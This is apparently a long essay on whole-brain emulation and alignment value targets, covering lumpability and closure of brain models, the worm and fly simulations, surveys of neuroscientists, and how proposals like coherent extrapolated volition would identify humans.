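But suppose the coin is flipped only when the neuron stops firing, and the neuron then stays in the state it landed in until it fires again. Neurons in *b* are more likely to fire, so one that has stayed quiet for a step is probably in *a*. Its chance of firing falls from 0.4 to about 0.33 after one quiet step and to 0.28 after two, but the two-state model still predicts 0.4. To improve the model, a modeller would have to track how long the neuron has been quiet or distinguish *a* from *b*.

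*Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) distinguishes *strong* lumping, which works whatever state the system starts in, from *weak* lumping, which may work only for particular starting probabilities. The coin-tossing neuron is only weakly lumpable. If a drug kept forcing quiet neurons into *b*, their true chance of firing would rise to 0.6, and the coarse model could not represent the change. An emulation of Ada with this flaw could pass every test under ordinary conditions and then go wrong when she was ill, drugged or somewhere very unfamiliar.

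Chalmers's rule for states is lumpability with every probability equal to 0 or 1, since every physical state labelled A must lead to a state labelled B. So lumpability can't rule out the object with a clock and a dial. Bizarre groupings can also pass the test, and an AI would still need something like his requirement about parts.

Checking a grouping is also much easier than finding one. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten states into blocks and more than 51 trillion ways to sort twenty, and a brain has vastly more than twenty states. Trying every grouping is hopeless even for chains of moderate size, so *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) offers a shortcut that uses the algebra of the table of probabilities.

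### Scale separation and computational closure

A coarse model can work when the details it leaves out occur at a very different scale from the behavior it simulates. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that processes can become independent of one another when they differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time. Atoms in a laser interact with light in complicated ways, but physicists can accurately simulate how the beam's patterns grow and fade without following the atoms. A turbulent fluid has no such gap between scales, so nobody can predict its large-scale flow without also simulating the small-scale flow.

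Version 2 of the neuron shows why it helps if a detail changes much faster than the behavior being modeled. If the neuron switches between *a* and *b* thousands of times before it can fire, it is about equally likely to fire whichever state it started in, so a model can ignore the difference. The model can't ignore it if switching takes about as long as firing.

Brains may not have a gap like this. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced decisions about what was sensed, so a very small disturbance can sometimes change behaviour. They suggest several places where a gap might let a model leave out detail, such as by replacing each synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for how it affects signals, or individual molecules with concentrations. They think it less likely that a model could replace neurons with the activity of small columns of them.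 They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no gap at any level. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020), the announcement of a workshop on this question, still describes a satisfactory gap as a hypothesis, which only experiments on real neurons can test.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of when a natural system has a level that works like software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. The paper defines three ways a level can be self-contained like this.

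A neuron can be described only by whether it is quiet or firing, or in more detail by its microstates. The quiet-or-firing level has *informational closure* if knowing the microstates as well as the past firing never improves forecasts of later firing. *Causal closure* depends on two machines that forecast the firing, one using only past firing and the other also using the microstates. Each is the smallest machine that forecasts as well as its data allow, and it treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same forecasts. The level has causal closure if the two machines have matching states. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level has informational closure if and only if it has causal closure.

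*Computational closure* is a weaker condition. The colleague now builds the smallest machine that forecasts the microstates themselves, and the level has computational closure if merging some of that machine's states gives the first scientist's machine. The coin-tossing neuron has computational closure because merging *a* with *b* gives the two-state model. But it lacks informational closure, because the colleague can tell *a* from *b* and so forecasts better. The neuron that stays in *a* or *b* while quiet has neither kind of closure. Causal closure is the safer standard for an emulation, since Rosas and colleagues point out that computational closure can fail when a system departs from its usual statistics.

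They show that some standard scientific models have causal closure. In one, 40 gas molecules share two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If 30 molecules are on the left, the left side loses one with probability *q* × 30/40, whichever 30 they are. Someone who wants to predict or control the number on each side gains nothing by tracking individual molecules.

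The Hopfield network is a model closer to the brain, in which simple artificial neurons store patterns of activity as memories. The strengths of the connections pull the network's activity towards the stored pattern it most resembles. If the network has stored five patterns, five numbers can describe how closely its current activity matches each one. These numbers determine every neuron's chance of being active at the next step, so they are enough to predict their own later values. Remembering therefore takes place at a level above the individual neurons.

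That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to emulate Ada with a coarse model, but the network has this level because its designers calculated every connection strength from the stored patterns, and brains didn't evolve that way. Rosas and colleagues also say that their method isn't straightforward to apply to data from large real systems, because the machines are hard to estimate. They don't claim that software-like levels could run on anything. What happens at the small scale determines which levels can exist above it, so some levels may need particular materials, much as Rosa Cao suspects. Anil Seth, a member of the team, thinks that only living systems are conscious, so a person can look for software-like levels in nature without being a computational functionalist.

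Closure also doesn't guarantee that a level contains anything worth keeping. In a ring of cells that are each on or off, a cell could be on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Whether the number of on cells is odd or even then never changes, which gives a perfectly closed level containing a single bit of information. Putting every possible state of Ada's brain into one block also gives a closed level, but it contains nothing about her.

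### Does the brain have a software level?

In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean objects to practical functionalism on the grounds that brains lack a separate level of software. For an upload to work, he says, such a level would have to be simple enough to simulate, causally closed, and complete enough to include everything about the person's experience. He argues that there was no evolutionary pressure to produce one. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many machines can run the same program, but a brain only ever has to run one mind.

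Separation also takes energy. McLean notes that chips which tie the program closely to the hardware can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. He compares natural selection, which doesn't plan ahead, to a hurried programmer who adds each feature by patching existing code until everything depends on everything else. If firing depends on chemistry, and the chemistry depends on temperature and electric fields, each detail modellers add requires them to add more, and they may run out of computing power before they reach a closed level.

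The evolutionary part of this argument doesn't seem very strong. A pocket calculator also runs only one program, on specialised hardware, yet its digits follow rules that can be stated without referring to electrons, so a system can have a closed level even if its program can't be changed. Rosas and colleagues also suggest a reason why organisms might have software-like levels. It is easy to warm a glass of water but almost impossible to steer one of its molecules. Living things survive by controlling themselves and their surroundings, and they can do this without using too much energy only if what they need to control responds to large-scale changes. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that brains have the level an upload would need.

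Critics have also replied that an algorithm can take inputs from lower-level physical processes and still be an algorithm. Suppose a program estimates a quantity by random sampling and gets its random numbers from a wind gauge. Reproducing a particular run exactly would require simulating the atmosphere, but the computer is still running a sampling program, and the weather isn't part of that program. With different wind it might print 7.98 instead of 8.01 when the true answer is 8, and either result would be acceptable. Likewise, an upload of Ada needn't reproduce the random noise in her brain, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom asked only for errors smaller than that noise.

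McLean accepts this about random noise, but he worries about small-scale details that affect the brain's processing systematically, so that a model without them would get the processing wrong. He also accepts that closure comes in degrees, since even a laptop with a loose wire departs from its official description. The sampling program still works if someone replaces its wind gauge with another source of random numbers, but it may give a wildly wrong answer if they replace the gauge with the average wind speed, because it depends on the variation. So modellers can't always average out the small-scale details, but they may be able to replace them with something that varies in the right way.

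It therefore matters whether the details that affect firing play a major part in what the brain computes. A commenter under *Is the mind a program?* suggests that leaving out fluctuations in ATP might only remove a source of error. McLean replies that there are so many such mechanisms that at least one probably matters. That seems right, but to support his conclusion he also has to show that the details that matter are too numerous, or too entangled, to summarise in a simple model. In version 2 of the neuron, for example, the difference between *a* and *b* matters a great deal, but a modeller can include it by adding one state.

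Some of the disagreement is about how exact the copy must be. McLean argues against an upload with the *same* experience as the original. Another commenter would accept a simulation that differed from him no more than he differs from himself when very short of sleep. A simulation at a given level of detail could easily meet that standard and still fail McLean's. The looser standard looks more sensible as a criterion for being human, because Ada is still human when she is very short of sleep.

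### Relevant to what?

Whether a detail can be ignored depends on what we want to predict. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a computer emulator, which can skip many of the original machine's steps and still reproduce the result of a calculation, but may need to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Similarly, a detail of Ada's brain might be irrelevant to her speech but important for her memory, values or experience.

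Suppose *a* and *b* give the neuron the same chance of firing, but firing from *b* also strengthens a synapse. A model that leaves out this difference will predict Ada's side of today's conversation almost perfectly, but a year later it will lack her memory of the conversation. Or suppose a slow chemical change makes her a little more forgiving. Testing an upload only on her vocabulary and her knowledge of her own past would not reveal that it lacked this change.

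Closure is harder to test for experience, because the test has to predict something scientists can record, and they can record speech or neural firing but not experience itself. Even if a level were perfectly closed for everything Ada says and does, Block could still think it left out the biology her experience depends on, and the mathematics couldn't settle that dispute.

Wishes raise a different problem, which is most serious for targets such as coherent extrapolated volition. An AI needs little detail to recognise Ada, because her face or fingerprints are enough. But to work out what she would want if she knew far more and had thought for decades longer, it would have to predict her in conditions no human has experienced. A model that is only weakly lumpable could fail there, even if it had matched her perfectly in every situation anyone could test.

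## How much neural detail a working brain emulation needs

Experiments will have to settle whether there is a level of detail at which a brain model could safely stop, and where that level is. Nobody has yet shown that a model of any animal's brain meets the standard for an emulation. But researchers have made serious attempts with a worm that has about 300 neurons and with the fruit fly, and neuroscientists know a good deal about how much disturbance a brain can tolerate.

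### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. In an informal poll, the participants broadly agreed that a human emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6 of the eleven. Two were more hopeful that a coarser model would be enough. Two others thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9, where a model tracks clusters of proteins inside each cell.

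For most levels, the roadmap estimates how much memory and processing power emulating a human brain would take, and when a million dollars would buy enough processing power. The earlier year in each row assumes that supercomputers keep getting cheaper at the then-current rate of tenfold every 3.7 years. The later year uses the rate for ordinary computers, tenfold every 6.4 years.

| Level | Finest detail in the model | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
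|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical currents and ion channels | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein clusters | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 |
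| 9 | Positions of protein clusters in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

The figure for level 5 assumes that the brain is divided into 10^15 compartments, about 10,000 per neuron. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10^22 operations per second. These are rough guesses, and the entries for level 4 actually multiply to 10^19, but a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. Choosing the wrong level matters much more, since going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the work by ten million and delays the earlier date by 25 years.

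Coarse models of the brain need less computing power but more understanding of how the brain works. A modeller who replaces a whole brain region with one module has to know what that region computes, while a model of single molecules relies on mechanics that physicists already understand well. Emulation at a middle level is attractive because engineers could in principle copy Ada's brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. They would need a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours.

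Hardware has since become less of an obstacle, at least for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor is fast enough, but it has less than a third of a terabyte of memory. The roadmap's level 5 estimate, scaled down to a mouse, which has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, is 10^19 operations per second, a hundred thousand times more. Much of the gap arises because the newer estimate models less detail, dividing each neuron into at most five compartments. Whether computers are powerful enough therefore still depends on how much detail the model must include for each neuron.

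### What researchers can record, map and model

Zanichelli and colleagues think a lack of data limits emulation more than a lack of computing power. Nobody has recorded every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. They mostly use calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow. It typically takes one to thirty images per second, too few to pick out single spikes in many neurons, and a session lasts minutes or hours. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain.

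Wiring is easier to study because researchers can map it in a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original map of the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Researchers have complete wiring maps for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill more than two billion terabytes.

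Electron microscope images also show very little about molecules, which determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it can also label particular proteins. For mammals, scientists may therefore get the full wiring and some of the chemistry, but recordings of activity from only a small share of the neurons. Nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how to do this in small animals, then applying the method to mice and humans.

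They also scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all of them. The top of their separate scale for emulations requires a verified wiring map, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting systems of chemical modulation. The scale covers only what a model contains, so a model could include all of this and still predict the animal badly.

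### A worm whose wiring is known

Biologists published the first map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work on slices from several worms, and they have since mapped about ten more animals. Yet no computer model does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons get no feedback from its body. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, senses its surroundings and reproduces the worm's zigzag path.

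Progress has been slow partly because wiring predicts neural activity poorly. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by switching neurons on one at a time. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held 113 awake worms still, activated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded which others responded. The experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

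A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't by itself predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole network, with connection strengths taken from the wiring maps, and activated its neurons one by one. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly in real worms. Overall, though, the model's R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

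They then let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, without letting it add new ones. The fit improved but remained poor, and some signals seemed to travel without any wiring, which suggests that unknown strengths were only part of the problem.

Neurons can release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but the response shrank or disappeared in mutants that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. They also found that such signals can arrive in less than a second, so neuropeptides do more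 than slowly change the worm's general state.

This is strong evidence against trying to emulate a worm from its wiring alone, though it may exaggerate the problem for larger animals. Drifting molecules cross a worm's head quickly, and Randi and colleagues point out that they might act more slowly or weakly in a mammal's brain. The worms were also unusual, since the genetic changes left them crawling at a fifth of normal speed or less. Some of the mismatch may come from wrong assumptions in the model, but many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no detectable response, and that result doesn't depend on the model.

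An emulation may not have to follow every neuropeptide, however. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation that used the measured responses as rules for how each neuron affects the others. It predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than either the raw wiring or the wiring-based model. The simulation includes the neuropeptides' effects on neurons but not the neuropeptides themselves, which is the sort of summary that practical functionalists need. In the real worms, though, one neuron's response to another could differ between trials, sometimes even in sign. If that variation reflects the worm's chemical state, a fixed rule for each pair will leave it out.

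Later studies check their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* activates the neurons of a simulated core circuit one at a time and compares the responses with the measured ones. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* finds that the groups of neurons in a wiring-based simulation differ meaningfully from those in the atlas, although the simulation and the atlas don't include exactly the same neurons.

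A program can also predict a worm's activity without modelling its biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and others, who trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. In this report's terms, such a program is an imitation of a nervous system, so good predictions of recorded activity don't show that a model works as the animal does. This is one reason Zanichelli and colleagues want tests in which experimenters disturb a neuron and check whether the model's response matches the animal's.

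### What the fly models have shown

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most successful model of a whole adult brain. The model has about 127,000 simulated neurons, wired according to a map of a female fruit fly's brain. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which is the same for the whole brain and is the only number that Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They took the rest from the map, earlier experiments and models, and predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

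Activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar sent a signal to a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times per second, the signal reached the motor neuron in every run. With the connection strengths randomly shuffled, it did so in only one run out of 100. So the response depended on the specific pattern of wiring, not just on the network's size and overall strength.

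Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90% on a test of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, not on the whole fly. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make that one motor neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate the same type in real flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
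| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no lift" would have been right about 92, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause a lift, with only one false alarm, even though it has just one adjustable number. This result covers only a yes-or-no prediction about one movement, and Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. They also tested the model on a second circuit, for grooming the antennae, and found that it again identified the relevant neurons.

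The model's mistakes suggest which details it is missing. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Activating a neuron that only inhibits others does nothing in the model, because there is no activity to suppress. This may be why the model missed a type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis. It also missed a type called Usnea, which may be because it leaves out neuropeptides. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing those neurons.

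In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, announced that it had connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, a report in The Decoder, describes a model of over 125,000 neurons that produced several behaviours in a virtual fly in a physics simulator. The company had published code for the brain model, which is based on the 2024 paper, but not for the link to the body. Outsiders would most need to examine that link, because the map of the female brain doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Engineers must therefore supply a component that turns brain signals into leg movements. If they train that component to walk, much of the skill may come from the training rather than the brain model.

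Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years of that announcement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current mouse projects aim to map 2 to 3% of the brain.

A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, removes part of this difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the finished maps of 2025, crediting Berg and others. By September 2026, enthusiasts were posting videos of simulated flies that used it to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run Doom and control a robot. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it had learned one track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top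 of the wiring, or changed the strengths of the connections until the simulated fly performed the task.

One could test such demonstrations as Shiu and colleagues tested their model, by shuffling the connections. If a simulated fly with shuffled connections learned Beat Saber just as well, the real wiring wasn't responsible for the performance. An AI asked to tell an upload of Ada (case C) from a program trained to imitate her (case D) would face a similar problem. Finding a scan of her brain in the program wouldn't show that the scan was producing the program's answers.

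Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". He adds that even a perfect wiring map omits how much current each synapse passes, how long it takes and the electrical properties of each neuron. Flies are also an easy case in one respect, because their brains are wired much alike and the wiring accounts for most of what they do. In a mammal's cortex, much more depends on learning. A model that gave every human the same standard connections would leave out most of what makes one person different from another.

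### Disturbances that minds survive

There is also evidence that much of the detail in a brain can change without changing the person. A fever warms every neuron in Ada's head. Coffee blocks receptors for adenosine, one of the signals that Rosa Cao doubted an artificial neuron could easily reproduce. Many people lose brain tissue to an injury or an operation and are still recognisably themselves. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons still responded to lines at the same angles.

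Memories can survive when the brain's electrical activity stops. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient until the heart and brain can safely go without blood flow, and electrical activity in the brain stops. *Structural brain preservation* notes that patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. An upload of Ada therefore probably wouldn't need a record of what every neuron was doing at the moment of the scan, though without one it might lose her last few thoughts.

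Cold also changes the brain's structure. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes hippocampal neurons that lose their spines, the tiny bumps that carry many of their synapses, when chilled and regrow them in the same places when warmed. Something other than the spines must determine where they regrow. A detailed enough scan of a cold brain could therefore miss the spines but still capture whatever the brain uses to rebuild them.

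The best-known modelling result on this side is from 2004. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, varying the synapse strengths and neuron properties. Very different combinations produced almost exactly the same rhythm. If brains work like this, an emulation needn't copy the animal's own value for every part, because those values may be only one of many sets that would work.

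A brain can tolerate changes in a process and still need the process. A car runs well over a range of tyre pressures, but it still needs tyres. Coffee leaves Ada the same person, but its caffeine wakes her up by blocking adenosine, and a model without adenosine would leave the caffeine nothing to block. Her brain may cope with a fever partly because other processes compensate for the heat, and a model that omitted them might be more fragile than she is.

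Only a small fraction of the 20 million versions of the stomach circuit behaved like the real animal's, so a modeller who picks values at random will probably get the wrong behaviour. Even two versions with the same rhythm might respond differently to heat or a drug.

### Details that seem hard to leave out

Shiu and colleagues treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, which seems too simple for the human cortex. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a cortical neuron would fire. A network needed five to eight layers to do this well. When they removed the neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. These receptors make the effect of one input depend on which other inputs arrive nearby at about the same time, so a branch of the neuron can do some processing of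 its own.

The neuron that the networks learned to mimic was itself a computer model, divided into compartments with ion channels, which is roughly level 5 on the roadmap's ladder. The result is therefore a reason to prefer level 5 to a simple version of level 4, but not a reason to go below level 5, because the model included nothing below that level. The experiment also shows that a program can reproduce such a neuron's firing without following the currents inside it, which may matter to engineers who want to save computing power. The result is sometimes taken to show that brains are too complicated to emulate, but it doesn't support a conclusion that broad.

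Chemical modulation is harder to summarise. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings of neuropeptides with receptors. Some neuropeptides and some receptors belong to several pairings. Researchers have sensors for watching only a few of the hundreds of such signals at work in the brains they study. Even a modeller who tracked only the molecules' concentrations would have to know how each one affects each type of cell.

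Learning is a larger omission, since the connections in most current models change little or not at all. If the value target depends on what Ada would want after decades more thought, the rules by which her synapses change could matter more than their present strengths. Those rules are hard to test with recordings that last hours at most. Zanichelli and colleagues note that, in every species they cover, the recordings so far are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life.

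The evidence suggests that a wiring map with identical point neurons is inadequate for emulating a mammal's brain, but there is little reason yet to think that an emulation must follow single molecules. That leaves roughly the range of detail that the Oxford workshop favoured in 2007, with the added requirement that the model learn. This range is wide, and nobody has built a model within it that behaves like a whole animal.

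### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. Most had presented at a computational neuroscience conference, and some specialized in memory. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than molecular details. This seems to support levels 4 and 5.

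Their answers about how to read a memory from a preserved brain were more cautious. A majority thought one would need to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Atomic detail was the only kind that most of them said one could ignore. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones if the strength of a synapse depends on its molecules. A scanner might then have to detect the molecules to work out the strength, but the running model might need only the strength. Uploading could therefore require a scan that is more detailed than the simulation.

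The survey also asked whether anyone could, in theory, build an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memories. The median estimated probability was 40% if the builders had a preserved brain and general knowledge of the species' neurons, and 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's brain cells while it was alive. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

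There was no consensus around these medians. When asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, respondents fell into two groups, one near 10% and the other near 75%, so the median of 41% describes few of them. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues shared their own estimate. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others answered the invitation. Experience in the relevant fields made no significant difference to the answers.

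People who work in biostasis, which preserves people after legal death in the hope that someone can revive them, are more optimistic. Of the 46 practitioners McKenzie and colleagues invited, 22 responded. Among those who gave a standard answer, 81% agreed that memories are mainly in the connections. On average, the practitioners estimated a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. This figure is useful mainly as a record of what insiders believe, because the sample is small and the question allowed for any future technology. McKenzie and colleagues also acknowledge that people who choose this field are likely to be more hopeful than other scientists.

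In the same survey, respondents disagreed more about whether an emulation would be a genuine revival, with 73% at least leaning towards yes and 23% leaning towards no. The worm and fly experiments could not have resolved this disagreement, because it is about whether a copy is the same individual.

### Function and experience

The experiments also don't show whether an emulation would have experiences, because they measure only which neurons fire, how a body moves and what an animal remembers. If a future emulation of a mouse, or of Ada, passed every such test, that result would rebut people who doubt that a computer could do what a brain does. It would show, for example, that Cao was too pessimistic about how much chemistry a copy has to reproduce. Searle, Block and Tononi could accept that result and still doubt that the emulation had experiences.

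Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with brain emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realisability, the view that different physical systems can have the same mental states. That seems right for skills and memories, which we identify largely by what they allow someone to do, but not for experience.

Asking the upload whether it is conscious wouldn't help much. One of the biostasis practitioners remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic afterwards, and that a sceptic's emulation would be uneasy. An accurate upload of Ada would likewise say that it was conscious because Ada would say so. Its answer would be evidence that the emulation is accurate but not, by itself, that it feels anything.

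Mineault also says that the virtual flies are not conscious. Functionalists can agree, since the models leave out so much of what a fly's brain does. Those who think that minds need living tissue also agree, but because the models are not alive. A much better fly model would therefore weaken only the functionalists' reason.

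## How proposed value targets would find the humans

An AI could serve Ada long before anyone could emulate her, but it would need a way to pick her out in its model of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky would have it consult existing humans and rely on it to understand what that means. Vanessa Kosoy would give it a mathematical test for finding the agents that could have prevented its creation. June Ku would give it models of human brains and have it work out each brain's values. These methods are still theoretical, and nobody has tried them on a real person.

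### Leaving "human" for the AI to interpret

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and decides to ask for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

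If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, it would be much harder to say what he would want a superintelligence to do. The AI would have to predict what he would think after years of learning and argument. Yudkowsky's target is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

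Three things can weaken a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability in what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if you gave them one but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the predictions are too chaotic, a young AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

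Yudkowsky's proposed AI would extrapolate the wishes of "humanity's billions as they exist today". He doesn't define "human" and intends this group only as a starting point. The AI would work out what program those billions would want to replace its first one, and their choice could change who counts. For example, they might extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

This makes the initial choice less final, though the people in the first round could still refuse to admit anyone else. Yudkowsky similarly worried that if 80% of humans turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might rewrite the program to include only themselves. He wouldn't build in a rule against this, since he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He allowed at most a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted result and switch the AI off, but couldn't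 edit the result.

Arbital gives a reason to start with a small group. If the first round included all mammals, their extrapolated wishes might be terrible, such as ruling as god-emperors over other, suffering animals, and they would have the votes to get their way. If the first round includes only humans, they can still bring in other mammals later if they would want to after enough thought. But the same reasoning would let the builders consult only themselves, as Arbital acknowledges. The case for including all living humans therefore still needs the arguments about fairness and conflict.

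Arbital also describes a fallback in case the project's contributors would find the first result intolerable. The AI would start again with all existing humans, but discard any part of their extrapolated reasoning that would ignore everyone else's wishes if it had unchecked power. Under this rule, every existing human would be included in the extrapolation base, but some of their wishes might not count.

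Infants are among the billions alive today, but Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to extrapolate each one alone. The idea that a baby will become an adult is in its genes and its parents, not in its mind at six months. An AI that followed only the baby's mind might turn it into something very strange. He describes this as knocking infants off their course "to becoming humans". So he uses "human" here for a kind of mind that people grow into, although his extrapolation base includes people who don't have one yet. He raises similar doubts about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. His answer is to let everyone's wishes affect what happens to them.

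An AI would therefore need to understand what its makers meant by "human", not just a dictionary definition. Arbital describes even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" as too complicated and value-laden to define formally. It suggests first building an AI that has learned to do what its makers know they mean, then asking that AI to carry out the proposal. That AI would have to judge for itself what its makers meant in the case of unusual beings.

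### How closely the AI would have to model people

Once the AI has found Ada, it still has to predict her extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky says the AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain state or only an approximate model of their mind. In principle, it should model each mind in as much detail as it needs to estimate the effects of more knowledge and time, but he suspects that many details would only add spread or would make no difference once the AI had combined everyone's wishes.

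The AI is trying to predict a population, which can be easier than predicting its members. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, which it can be without knowing whether Ada would agree. He even suggests that very crude models might be enough to get some answers right if people want only emergency help from the AI. Such models require far less than emulation does, but an AI that used them might serve humanity without having learned much about Ada.

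There may also be an upper limit on detail, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of Ada might itself be a person, created just to make a prediction. In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted to forbid sentient simulations but worried that this could bias the predictions, including predictions of what people would decide about which simulations are sentient. He had no solution at the time. So even an AI that consulted only living humans would need a view about which computations have experiences before it began.

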